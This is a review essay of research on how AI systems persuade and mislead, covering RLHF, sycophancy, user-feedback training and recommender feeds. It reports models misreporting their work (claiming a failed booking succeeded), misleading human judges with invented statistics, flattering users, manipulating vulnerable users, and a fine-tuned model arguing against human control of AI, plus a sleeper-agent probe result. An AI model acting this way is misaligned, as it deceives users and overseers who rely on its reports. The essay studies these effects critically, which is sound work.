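shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)) × one-off bias

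Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.5, λ is 0.3, *m* is 0.9 and the AI pulls towards 0.8. One round of editing moves the average by 0.03. But people absorb part of that change and write new posts from their changed opinions, which the AI edits too. The average settles about 0.057 above where it started, nearly twice the shift from a single round.

In simulations on real networks of Twitter followers, where 60 per cent of users let Gemma 3 edit their posts, the shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The simulations assume that people keep averaging their friends' opinions and accept every edit. The effect would be weaker if users rewrote suggestions that sounded wrong, and nobody has yet measured it in a live network.

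### One guideline on X

Tsirtsis and colleagues traced one slant to a particular sentence. On the social network X, users can press an "Explain this post" button, and Grok, xAI's chatbot, adds three short claims as context. The researchers took 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them and ran each through the published prompt five times, which produced 1,170 claims. Another model, GPT-5.4, then labelled each claim's stance.

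For posts that supported abortion rights, 35 per cent of Grok's claims agreed with the post, 10 per cent disagreed and the rest were neutral. For anti-abortion posts, most claims agreed and 4 per cent disagreed. After adjusting for repeated measurements of the same post, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated that Grok agreed with anti-abortion posts 24 percentage points more often than with posts supporting abortion rights (plausible range 9 to 38 points).

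The prompt contained four guidelines for a good answer, and the researchers removed one at a time. One of them told Grok to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for boldly unconventional). This guideline added about 20 points to the difference, and without it the remaining slant was no longer statistically significant.

The guideline doesn't mention abortion. Whoever wrote it may have wanted a contrarian tone and never thought about the subject, in which case the slant is a design effect and removing the sentence should largely fix it. If X wanted to move readers towards conservative views, the same sentence would be an instruction to persuade. The audit doesn't show which was intended. It found a slant in Grok's claims but didn't measure whether they changed anyone's mind.

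### Is a reason a persuasive technique?

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) tried to count how often chatbots use persuasive techniques in everyday conversations. They made opening questions from 40 popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. Language models then played both sides of 6,000 conversations, with the simulated user following one of 15 styles, such as venting or arguing. Some chatbots had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, and the others had only minimal instructions. Another model labelled each reply using a list of 40 techniques.

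Of 7,657 replies that chatbots wrote without being told to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one persuasion technique. Of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts, 63.4 per cent did. The most common technique in the chatbots' replies was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9 per cent of them and in 22.6 per cent of the human comments. People used negative emotion and personal testimony more than chatbots did.

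The labels behind these numbers do not separate persuasion from ordinary explanation. Logical appeal was most common, at 82 per cent, in replies to questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. A chatbot could hardly explain why the sky is blue without giving a chain of reasons. Klenk treats indifference to revealing reasons as the mark of manipulation, so giving a relevant reason would even count in the chatbot's favour. Poungpeth and colleagues accept that finding a technique in a message does not show that the message persuades. Length also weakens the comparison with people, since a long chatbot reply has more room for at least one technique than a short comment does.

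The labelling was also imperfect. Two human experts independently labelled 53 chatbot replies and reached an agreement score of 0.85 across all labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The score fell to 0.60 when every technique counted equally, so they agreed less about the rarer ones. The users were simulated, so the study could not show whether the replies changed people's opinions.

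Instructing chatbots to persuade changed how often they used each technique. Logical appeal rose only modestly, to 77.4 per cent. Framing, which means presenting information to favour one conclusion, rose by 18 percentage points from 34.3 per cent. Encouraging the user to reflect fell from about 21 per cent of replies to 3.7 per cent. The instructed chatbots still gave reasons, but they seldom invited the user to weigh them. Poungpeth and colleagues would have missed this difference if they had reported only whether a reply contained any technique, because nearly every reply contained one even without the instruction.

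### What happens when users push back

People who doubt an answer often ask the chatbot to justify it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to keep it and add more statistics. When they questioned it further, GPT-4 apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but still didn't change its conclusion. If they continued to doubt it, it used a wider mixture of arguments and claims to credibility. Stackpole (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244 in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*. The 72 may be only those who tried to check the model's work.

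Downes (2026) objects that the study used a model from 2023, that its business problem may have had no correct answer, and that defending an answer is a natural response to a request to validate it. The last objection is strong, because a good analyst who is right will also produce more figures when a client asks for them. The important comparison is therefore between GPT-4's replies when its recommendation was sound and when it was not. If GPT-4 defended both kinds of recommendation in the same way, the consultants could not use the defence to judge whether a recommendation was sound. The researchers attribute the behaviour to the system being built to be engaging, but they can't establish that cause from conversation logs.

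In another case, the chatbot gave way when challenged. *Honest Non-Signals* (2026), a commentary on Maynard's hypothesis, describes a user showing the chatbot Claude an altered version of a famous optical illusion in which one of two circles really was larger. Claude identified the larger circle. When the user asked whether this was the famous illusion, Claude apologised and said that the circles were the same size. An apology from a person suggests that they have looked again and found a mistake, but here Claude had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A single anecdote can't show how often this happens. Still, together with the consultants' experience, it suggests that arguing with a chatbot is a poor way to check its answers, because whether it holds firm or gives way may not depend on who is right.

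### Persuading without a prompt

GPT-4 produced its defence only after the consultants questioned it. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model would argue for a claim when its instructions gave it no side to take. The study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and a test with 600 claims ranging from plain facts to calls for violence. A simulated user expressed doubt about a claim, and the model's instructions told it only to respond accordingly. Another model then judged whether Qwen's first reply tried to persuade the user of the claim.

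Chang and colleagues then altered the model, first by steering it and then by fine-tuning it. Steering adds a pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs, and they used it to make the model behave as if it were evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts. This changed the model's character as expected but had little consistent effect on how often it tried to persuade. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, had much larger effects. The table gives the share of first replies that argued for the claim.

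| Type of claim | Original model | After training on harmless persuasion | After training on "evil" replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless fact | 91% | 93% | 6% |
| Harmless opinion | 59% | 72% | 30% or lower* |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% | 82% |

\* The exact figure is 29 per cent.

The original model argued for controversial claims, such as that abortion should be illegal, in 78 per cent of replies. Training on harmless persuasion barely changed that share (77 per cent), while training on "evil" replies cut it to 30 per cent.

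The original model's 91 per cent on harmless facts raises the same problem as the label "logical appeal". If a user doubts something true, a reply explaining why it is true counts as an attempt to persuade, though most people would want that reply. The 23 per cent on conspiracy theories is harder to excuse. The test counts only arguments for a claim, so it misses replies that argue against a conspiracy theory and may understate how often the model takes sides.

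The result for harmless persuasion is the most relevant to unintended influence. Chang and colleagues trained the model on about a thousand arguments about harmless topics, after removing every argument that relied on deception. The model still became more than twice as likely to argue for conspiracy theories, and in rare cases it began to argue for plainly harmful acts. Its arguments on the training topics are optimised persuasion, but nobody trained it to defend conspiracy theories. A developer who trains a chatbot to recommend products could unintentionally make it argue for other things too, but one small model trained on one set of arguments is weak evidence that this happens in general.

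## What happens when a model is trained on human approval?

Chang and colleagues trained their model on persuasive arguments. Developers who use RLHF train models to give answers that people rate highly, which sounds more innocent. But a model can earn a high rating with an answer that is right or one that only looks right. Which kind it learns to give depends on what the raters can check and how their mistakes get into the model.

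Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards that people easily confuse:

- True correctness: whether the answer is right, as careful experts with no time limit would judge it. This is what developers want, but it costs too much to measure for every training answer.
- Human rating: what one person, usually in a hurry, thinks of the answer.
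- Training proxy: an automatic score that imitates human ratings. Training raises only this number directly.

If hurried raters tend to approve answers that quote statistics, the proxy trained on their ratings copies that preference, and the model learns to quote more statistics, both real and invented. Later readers share the raters' weakness, so their approval rises too.

Many flaws in a training proxy don't fool people. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model that scored well on an automatic measure even though people could barely read its summaries, so the problem was obvious to anyone who looked. A flaw that the proxy has copied from people is harder to notice, because the developers who check the model share it.

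### What raters reward

Raters tend to approve flawed answers that are long, assertive or in agreement with the user. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five publicly available reward models, four of them recent, had learned the same tendencies.

One test of length bias used school maths problems to compare a wrong answer with a correct one of about the same length, then with a padded version of the correct one that was nearly three times as long. The oldest reward model did no better than chance when the lengths matched but often chose the padded answers, so it was rewarding length. The makers of several newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and these models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

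Reward models' bias towards assertive answers has been harder to correct. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

To test whether reward models favour agreement with users, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. With the suggestion added, the reward models favoured the wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Removing a single pattern from a reward model's internal activity could reduce its bias against hedging, but the same method failed for agreement because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. Users are often right, so it makes some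 sense for a reward model to treat their opinion as evidence.

### How a bias grows in training

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training affects a bias of this kind. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. They studied the case where a model endorses a user's false belief.

In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's score, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Take the simplest case, in which every answer that agrees with the false belief scores *d* points more than every answer that corrects it. If the model agreed with a share *p* of false beliefs before training, its new share is

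*p*′ = *p*e^(β*d*) / (*p*e^(β*d*) + 1 − *p*)

If a model agreed 20 per cent of the time before training, and *d* and β both equal 1, it will agree 40 per cent of the time afterwards. Doubling β raises this to 65 per cent. If the reward model instead scores corrections one point higher, and β is 1, agreement falls from 20 per cent to 8. This kind of training can only change how often the model gives answers it already gives, so with *d* and β both at 1, a model that agreed once in a thousand answers would still agree fewer than three times in a thousand.

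The gap *d* comes from comparisons between agreeing and correcting answers. It can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten different corrections. The agreeing answer beats nine of them 60 per cent of the time, but the tenth correction is so clear that the agreeing answer beats it only 1 per cent of the time. The standard reward model converts each result into a difference in score, about +0.41 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth. The average is slightly below zero, so the reward favours correction.

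Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in public reward models. For each question that contained a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions, the endorsements scored higher on average. They then drew several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest score, which is a simple way of optimising for a reward. Drawing more answers made the model more sycophantic on the questions where endorsement scored higher and more truthful on the others.

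Training on approval doesn't always change a model's behaviour in the same direction. The calculation assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, which real training lacks, but the results of the experiment with real reward models shifted as the calculation predicted.

### An experiment with real judges

Wen and colleagues used two tasks to test whether a model trained on approval would mislead actual people. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that puzzle, 34 on average.

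Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One was trained to predict people's verdicts on similar arguments. The other was a general reward model based on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their prompts and pick the better one. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for that task, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They chose this reward because judges in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests. It matched the judges' verdicts almost as well as the judges matched one another.

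Thirty-five people hired through a freelancing site judged the arguments. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

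| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after RLHF | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that judges accept as correct) rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't making less effort.

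The judges' comments help to explain the change. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the original's inventions were sometimes nonsense, while the trained model produced plausible statistics. The original sometimes started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which alerted the judges. The trained model defended the same answer throughout. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the student judges relied on tests, which the code often passed. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same puzzle passed 58.3 per cent of them, but it was clear enough for the judge to see that it was wrong.

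As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of human approval. These models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. Approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the control model learned to pick the right option but not to explain it well, and judges often marked themselves unsure.

They also tried to detect the misleading outputs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Other researchers had deliberately trained a deceptive model, called a "sleeper agent", to write flawed code whenever a trigger appears in its prompt. A probe could distinguish that model's good and bad programs almost perfectly, scoring 99.3 per cent where chance is 50. A similar probe did hardly better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

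Wen and colleagues conclude that detectors that work on planted deception may fail on the unintended kind. A simpler possible explanation for the probe's failure is that there was no deception to find, because a small model that writes a faulty program may have no internal sign that the program is faulty. The sleeper agent, by contrast, writes bad code in response to a trigger it recognises.

### What the re-examination left standing

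Other researchers often cited the experiment as proof that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed its code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this incentive has led production systems trained on user feedback to do so. But they dispute the claim that the experiment used a standard set-up.

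In the question-answering task, the reward models scored each argument without access to the passage it was about. The language model received only the opening of the passage, which in about 87 per cent of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question. In those cases neither the language model nor the reward model could identify the right answer, so training could optimise only the quality of the argument. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

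They then repaired the version with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy after training reached about 70 per cent, compared with about 50 in the original, which is no better than guessing. When they kept the other changes but withheld the passages again, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original model could not improve because it lacked the text. The misleading pattern seems to have also depended on the older model or its prompts, so the finding is fragile.

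Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that real judges with little time can't read long sources either, and that many companies shorten their training texts to save computing power. The first point has some force, but a judge with three minutes can at least look up a quotation in the passage, which a reward model can't do if it was never given the passage. The critics also note that the published paper did not mention the missing text.

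The measurements on people still hold for those particular models. Real judges accepted more of their wrong answers, even with the passage available. But the question-answering results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. They are better read as an extreme version of the case where the rater could verify six questions in ten, in which the rater can verify none. Something similar can happen when raters watch a robot through a camera that shows only part of the scene.

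The programming result is more reliable. About a third of the puzzle descriptions were missing their endings, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They did not retrain the programming models or repeat any of the human judging. These findings all concern small models from 2023, and for more capable models, being right may more often be the easiest way to get a high score.

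### Sycophancy

The evidence on sycophancy comes from more sources and does not depend on one piece of code. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues labelled the answers in a well-known set of preference data from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, and tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also favoured truthful answers, so a model trained on their choices would have to trade agreement against truthfulness whenever a user was wrong.

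Later work has narrowed the finding. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of preference data, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the difference varied between the sets and was often largest where agreement was appropriate. This fits Shapira and colleagues' result that the reward favours endorsement on a minority of questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, likewise concludes that RLHF does not increase sycophancy uniformly and that the direction of its effect depends on bias in the preference comparisons.

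Shapira and colleagues suggest one reason why the data sets might differ. A rater who shares a user's mistake will prefer the answer that repeats it, and a rater is most likely to share the mistake when the rater is the user. They therefore expect more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own prompts, as on Chatbot Arena, than when strangers rate them. They did not test this conjecture.

Sycophancy became a public problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user told the model that they felt like both a god and a prophet, and it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that it had given too much weight to short-term signals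 of what users liked. OpenAI was trying to please its users, and the update presumably looked like an improvement on those signals.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy was across 11 models and how it affected people. They studied more than agreement with factual claims. A chatbot can flatter users while contradicting them, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

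The headline figure, that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", appears to be a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase, which would mean a rise from, say, 39 per cent to 58. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time and the models averaged about 87 per cent, a difference of 48 points. The models also endorsed 51 per cent of actions in a set of Reddit posts where the community had ruled against the poster, and 47 per cent of actions in a set of statements about deception, illegality and other harms. The 49 is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47.

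The Reddit figure needs some care because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, which set the human endorsement rate at zero. A model that decided each case by tossing a coin would have endorsed about half of them. The result on general advice is better evidence that models lean towards the user, although endorsing someone's plan is often harmless.

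The experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. About 1,600 imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply, which either took their side or did not. The other 800 discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic version felt about 25 per cent more "in the right" than those who talked to the critical version, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. Because everyone talked to one of these two versions, part of the difference may come from the critical version making people doubt themselves. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were keener to use it again.

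One of these experiments bears on Maynard's idea that a friendly, humanlike manner lowers people's guard. Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, informal style and others in a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and neither did their belief about whether the reply came from a human or an AI. Being told that they had acted well did influence them. These results don't rule out Maynard's hypothesis, which mainly concerns trust in factual claims, but they count against the view that tone is the main reason people are swayed.

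The models in the study date from the time of GPT-4o, so the percentages may not describe the systems people use at the end of 2026. The incentive to flatter probably remains. As long as people prefer replies that take their side, a company that trains on their preferences will have to counteract that bias in its data to avoid flattery.

### When the user is the rater

Most RLHF relies on paid raters, but companies also get thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from their users for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns from this kind of feedback. They used other language models to simulate users, because it would be unethical to let a chatbot try out harmful behaviour, such as encouraging drug use, on real people.

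In one study, researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that almost always behaved well because of its safety training. After each round of conversations, they trained it towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from replies that got a thumbs-down. Harmful habits appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Admitting the failure earned bad feedback, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking. In another setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted approval for violence, theft or drug use.

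Realistically, not every user would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues made only some of them do so. If two users in a hundred give a thumbs-up for encouragement and the other 98 give one for sensible advice, a chatbot that gives everyone sensible advice pleases 98 people, but one that can tell the two groups apart can please all hundred. The model learned to tell them apart using clues in the background information about each user. It encouraged the vulnerable 2 per cent and gave suitable advice to nearly everyone else. In the main version, those clues suggested that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect also appeared when the background did not mention gullibility.

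Standard tests missed most of this behaviour. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, and when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the scores showed no difference. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Another attempted fix used a second model to screen out harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about its success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

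Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harm, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how many real people would respond this way. It shows that a small group of such users can be enough for a model to learn harmful behaviour, and that the model can learn to single them out without being told to.

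This result comes closer to functional intent than anything in Wen and colleagues' experiment. When only the user's character traits changed, the model's advice changed too, at the point where encouragement would stop earning approval. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before replying, it sometimes wrote about how to manipulate the user, nearly always for the user's supposed good. But the written reasoning may not reflect what produces the reply, and the training could also have simply taught the model to associate certain descriptions with an encouraging tone. Williams and colleagues leave the question of intent open.

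A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will score it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When a model is trained on user feedback instead, the user reveals a lot during the conversation, and the person whose opinion the model is influencing also supplies the reward.

### Persuasion under another name?

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that RLHF makes language models more persuasive as well as better at dealing with people. Some would go further and say that approval training is persuasion training, since a rating records what the rater believes. A company that tested thousands of advertisements on paid viewers and kept the best-liked ones, without ever looking at the product, would clearly be optimising for persuasion. Wen and colleagues' control run supports this view. The models trained on true correctness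 got better at the task but gained little extra approval, so a developer choosing between the models by their ratings could have picked the misleading one.

The comparison with advertisements fails because raters do sometimes assess whether an answer is correct. Truthful answers won more comparisons in Sharma and colleagues' data, and the reward favoured correcting the user on most of the questions that Shapira and colleagues tested. The repaired experiment by Chandna and colleagues is stronger evidence. Its reward model came from the same kind of human preferences as before, but it could now compare each argument with the passage, and the model trained with it became more accurate. Better information would not have this effect on the pharmacy chain's chatbot, because a model rewarded for sales would use whatever it learned about ibuprofen to sell more of it.

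This suggests that we can tell whether a model was trained to persuade by asking whether it would learn something different if raters could check its answers. If it would, the developers wanted good answers but measured them poorly. If it would learn the same thing, because the reward depends on what people believe or do regardless of whether the answer is true, the developers were training it to persuade. By this test most RLHF is not persuasion training, although it may produce much the same model on questions that no rater can check.

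Training on user feedback is harder to defend. The thumbs-up in Williams and colleagues' therapy conversations came from people who got the reply they wanted, and more facts about drug use might not have changed their ratings. A developer can still say that it wanted satisfied users and never meant to flatter or mislead them, which was a reasonable defence before April 2025. A company that has since seen what such signals reward and still uses them without correction is at least reckless about how its model wins approval.

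## How do recommender systems exploit habits of attention and choice?

Recommender systems choose and order the posts, videos or search results that a person sees. They learn mostly from behaviour that people don't intend as a judgment, such as clicking a link or letting a video run, rather than from deliberate ratings such as a thumbs-up. These signals are easy to collect in large numbers, but they reflect people's habits as well as their wishes, and one of the strongest habits is starting at the top of a list.

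### The pull of the top place

Suppose the clinic from the ibuprofen example lists its leaflets on back pain in alphabetical order. "Aspirin" will get more clicks than "Yoga", even if patients would find both equally useful, because many of them never scroll to the end. The list's design alone causes this difference, since clicks don't change the order.

Researchers who study search engines call it position bias, and they usually model it like this:

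P(click) = P(examined at that rank) × P(relevant)

A person clicks a result only if they look at it and find it relevant, and its rank affects only whether they look. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) found that the strength of this position bias varies with the kind of information people want. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) accordingly lets the chance of looking depend on the search context as well as the rank.

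The model leaves out a second habit, which is trusting a result because it is ranked highly. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) explains that the model assumes rank stops mattering once somebody has looked at a result. But if people assume the top result is the best, they will judge it more favourably than if it were ranked lower, and the model will count some of that trust as attention.

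Now suppose the clinic sorts two leaflets by the number of clicks each has received. The leaflets are equally relevant, in that 40 per cent of the patients who look at either one will click it. About 90 per cent of patients look at the first place and 45 per cent at the second. Leaflet A gets an early lead by luck and goes to the top. Of the next thousand patients, about 360 click A and 180 click B, so A's lead keeps growing, and the clinic's records seem to show that patients prefer A by two to one. Even if B were better, and 70 per cent of the patients who looked at it clicked it, it would get only 315 clicks per thousand patients from second place, still fewer than A.

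The clinic could correct its figures by dividing each leaflet's count by the chance that patients looked at it. For the two equal leaflets, 360 / 0.9 and 180 / 0.45 both come to 400. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) uses the same idea to train ranking systems, because training them directly on clicks makes them perform worse than they could. The correction is only as good as the estimates of how many people look at each place.

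Sorting by clicks also turns the design effect into a very simple form of approval-driven gaming, since the software needs no information about the patients beyond a running count of clicks.

### Popularity that feeds on itself

Many sites also display how popular each item is, which adds social proof to the effect of rank. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this with a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the band and song names. The rest also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided the second group into eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. The worlds had the same songs and similar listeners,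 so if different songs became hits in different worlds, song quality could not explain the difference.

In the first experiment, the website shuffled the grid of songs for each participant, so no song benefited from its position for long. The counts still made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular, in all eight worlds, than they were among people who chose without seeing the counts. They also made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

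In the second experiment, the songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and success became both more unequal and less predictable. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to a stronger social signal, but a sorted column also introduces position bias, and the design doesn't show how much each contributed. The researchers suspect that social influence is far stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it.

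A later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, shows that displayed popularity need not be real to influence choices. Researchers inverted the songs' displayed popularity in a market with 12,207 participants. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the inversion did not sustain itself across the market as a whole. The researchers deliberately misled people, but an accurate counter can have a similar effect because its totals partly reflect the luck of the first few downloads.

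### A long visit can be a bad sign

Designers often judge whether people enjoy a service by measuring engagement, such as clicks, replies and watch time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this proxy can fail even when a platform only wants its users to be happy. They compare the platform to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill.

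In their model, a user looks at one item after another and has two ways of deciding whether to continue. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the user, on reflection, still wants more. There is also a probability *p* that the item triggers an impulse to go on, and the impulse acts first. The authors call *p* the content's "moreishness". An item is worth *v* on average while the user still wants more and nothing afterwards, and each item takes time that would be worth *W* elsewhere. If the user visits at all, then

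expected items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit the user wants. The second covers the overrun, when the user keeps going on impulse and loses *W* with every item. The table gives the results for *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net value |
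|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| At the limit | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 0.933 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

The last two rows have the same average visit of 15 items, yet one user gains nothing and the other gains more than anyone else in the table. A platform that measures only the length of visits cannot tell these users apart. If it makes its content more moreish than the limit, a user who expects to stay too long stops coming. The platform sees engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quits.

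A change that increases moreishness can still benefit the user, up to a point, if it also makes each item more valuable. Suppose *v* rises by 0.4 as *p* goes from 0 to 1. The user does best when *p* is 0.5, with visits of 11 items and a net value of 6. But engagement keeps rising until visits last nearly 19 items, by which point the net value has again fallen to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues' analysis is theoretical, and it assumes that users correctly predict how much a visit will be worth. Users who underestimate the overrun might keep returning for visits with negative value, which would be worse than anything in the table. However, real platforms have more information than the length of a visit, and they can ask users what they think.

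### What Twitter's users wanted to see

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm had selected for each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about all the tweets in mixed order. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting behaviour such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The tweets from followed accounts provided a baseline, which was needed because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

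The tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Readers felt worse about that side after reading them (0.17). They reported more happiness but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected the algorithm to leave people happier and less angry, reasoning that a pleasant feed should bring them back. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the algorithm's choices only slightly higher than the chronological ones overall (0.06), and they rated its political choices lower (0.18). Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm chose their tweets.

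Milli and colleagues then built a hypothetical feed for each user from the ten tweets that user most wanted out of the roughly twenty collected. These feeds were less angry and less partisan. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Users' considered preferences seem to be biased too, so a platform that followed them perfectly would still favour its users' political side. However, with only about twenty tweets to choose from, users may have had few civil tweets from opponents to pick.

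Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest how a feed can diverge from its users' values. They compared the stated values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring for others. Posts from accounts users followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted had a weak negative correlation with them (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study it disappeared for Republicans.

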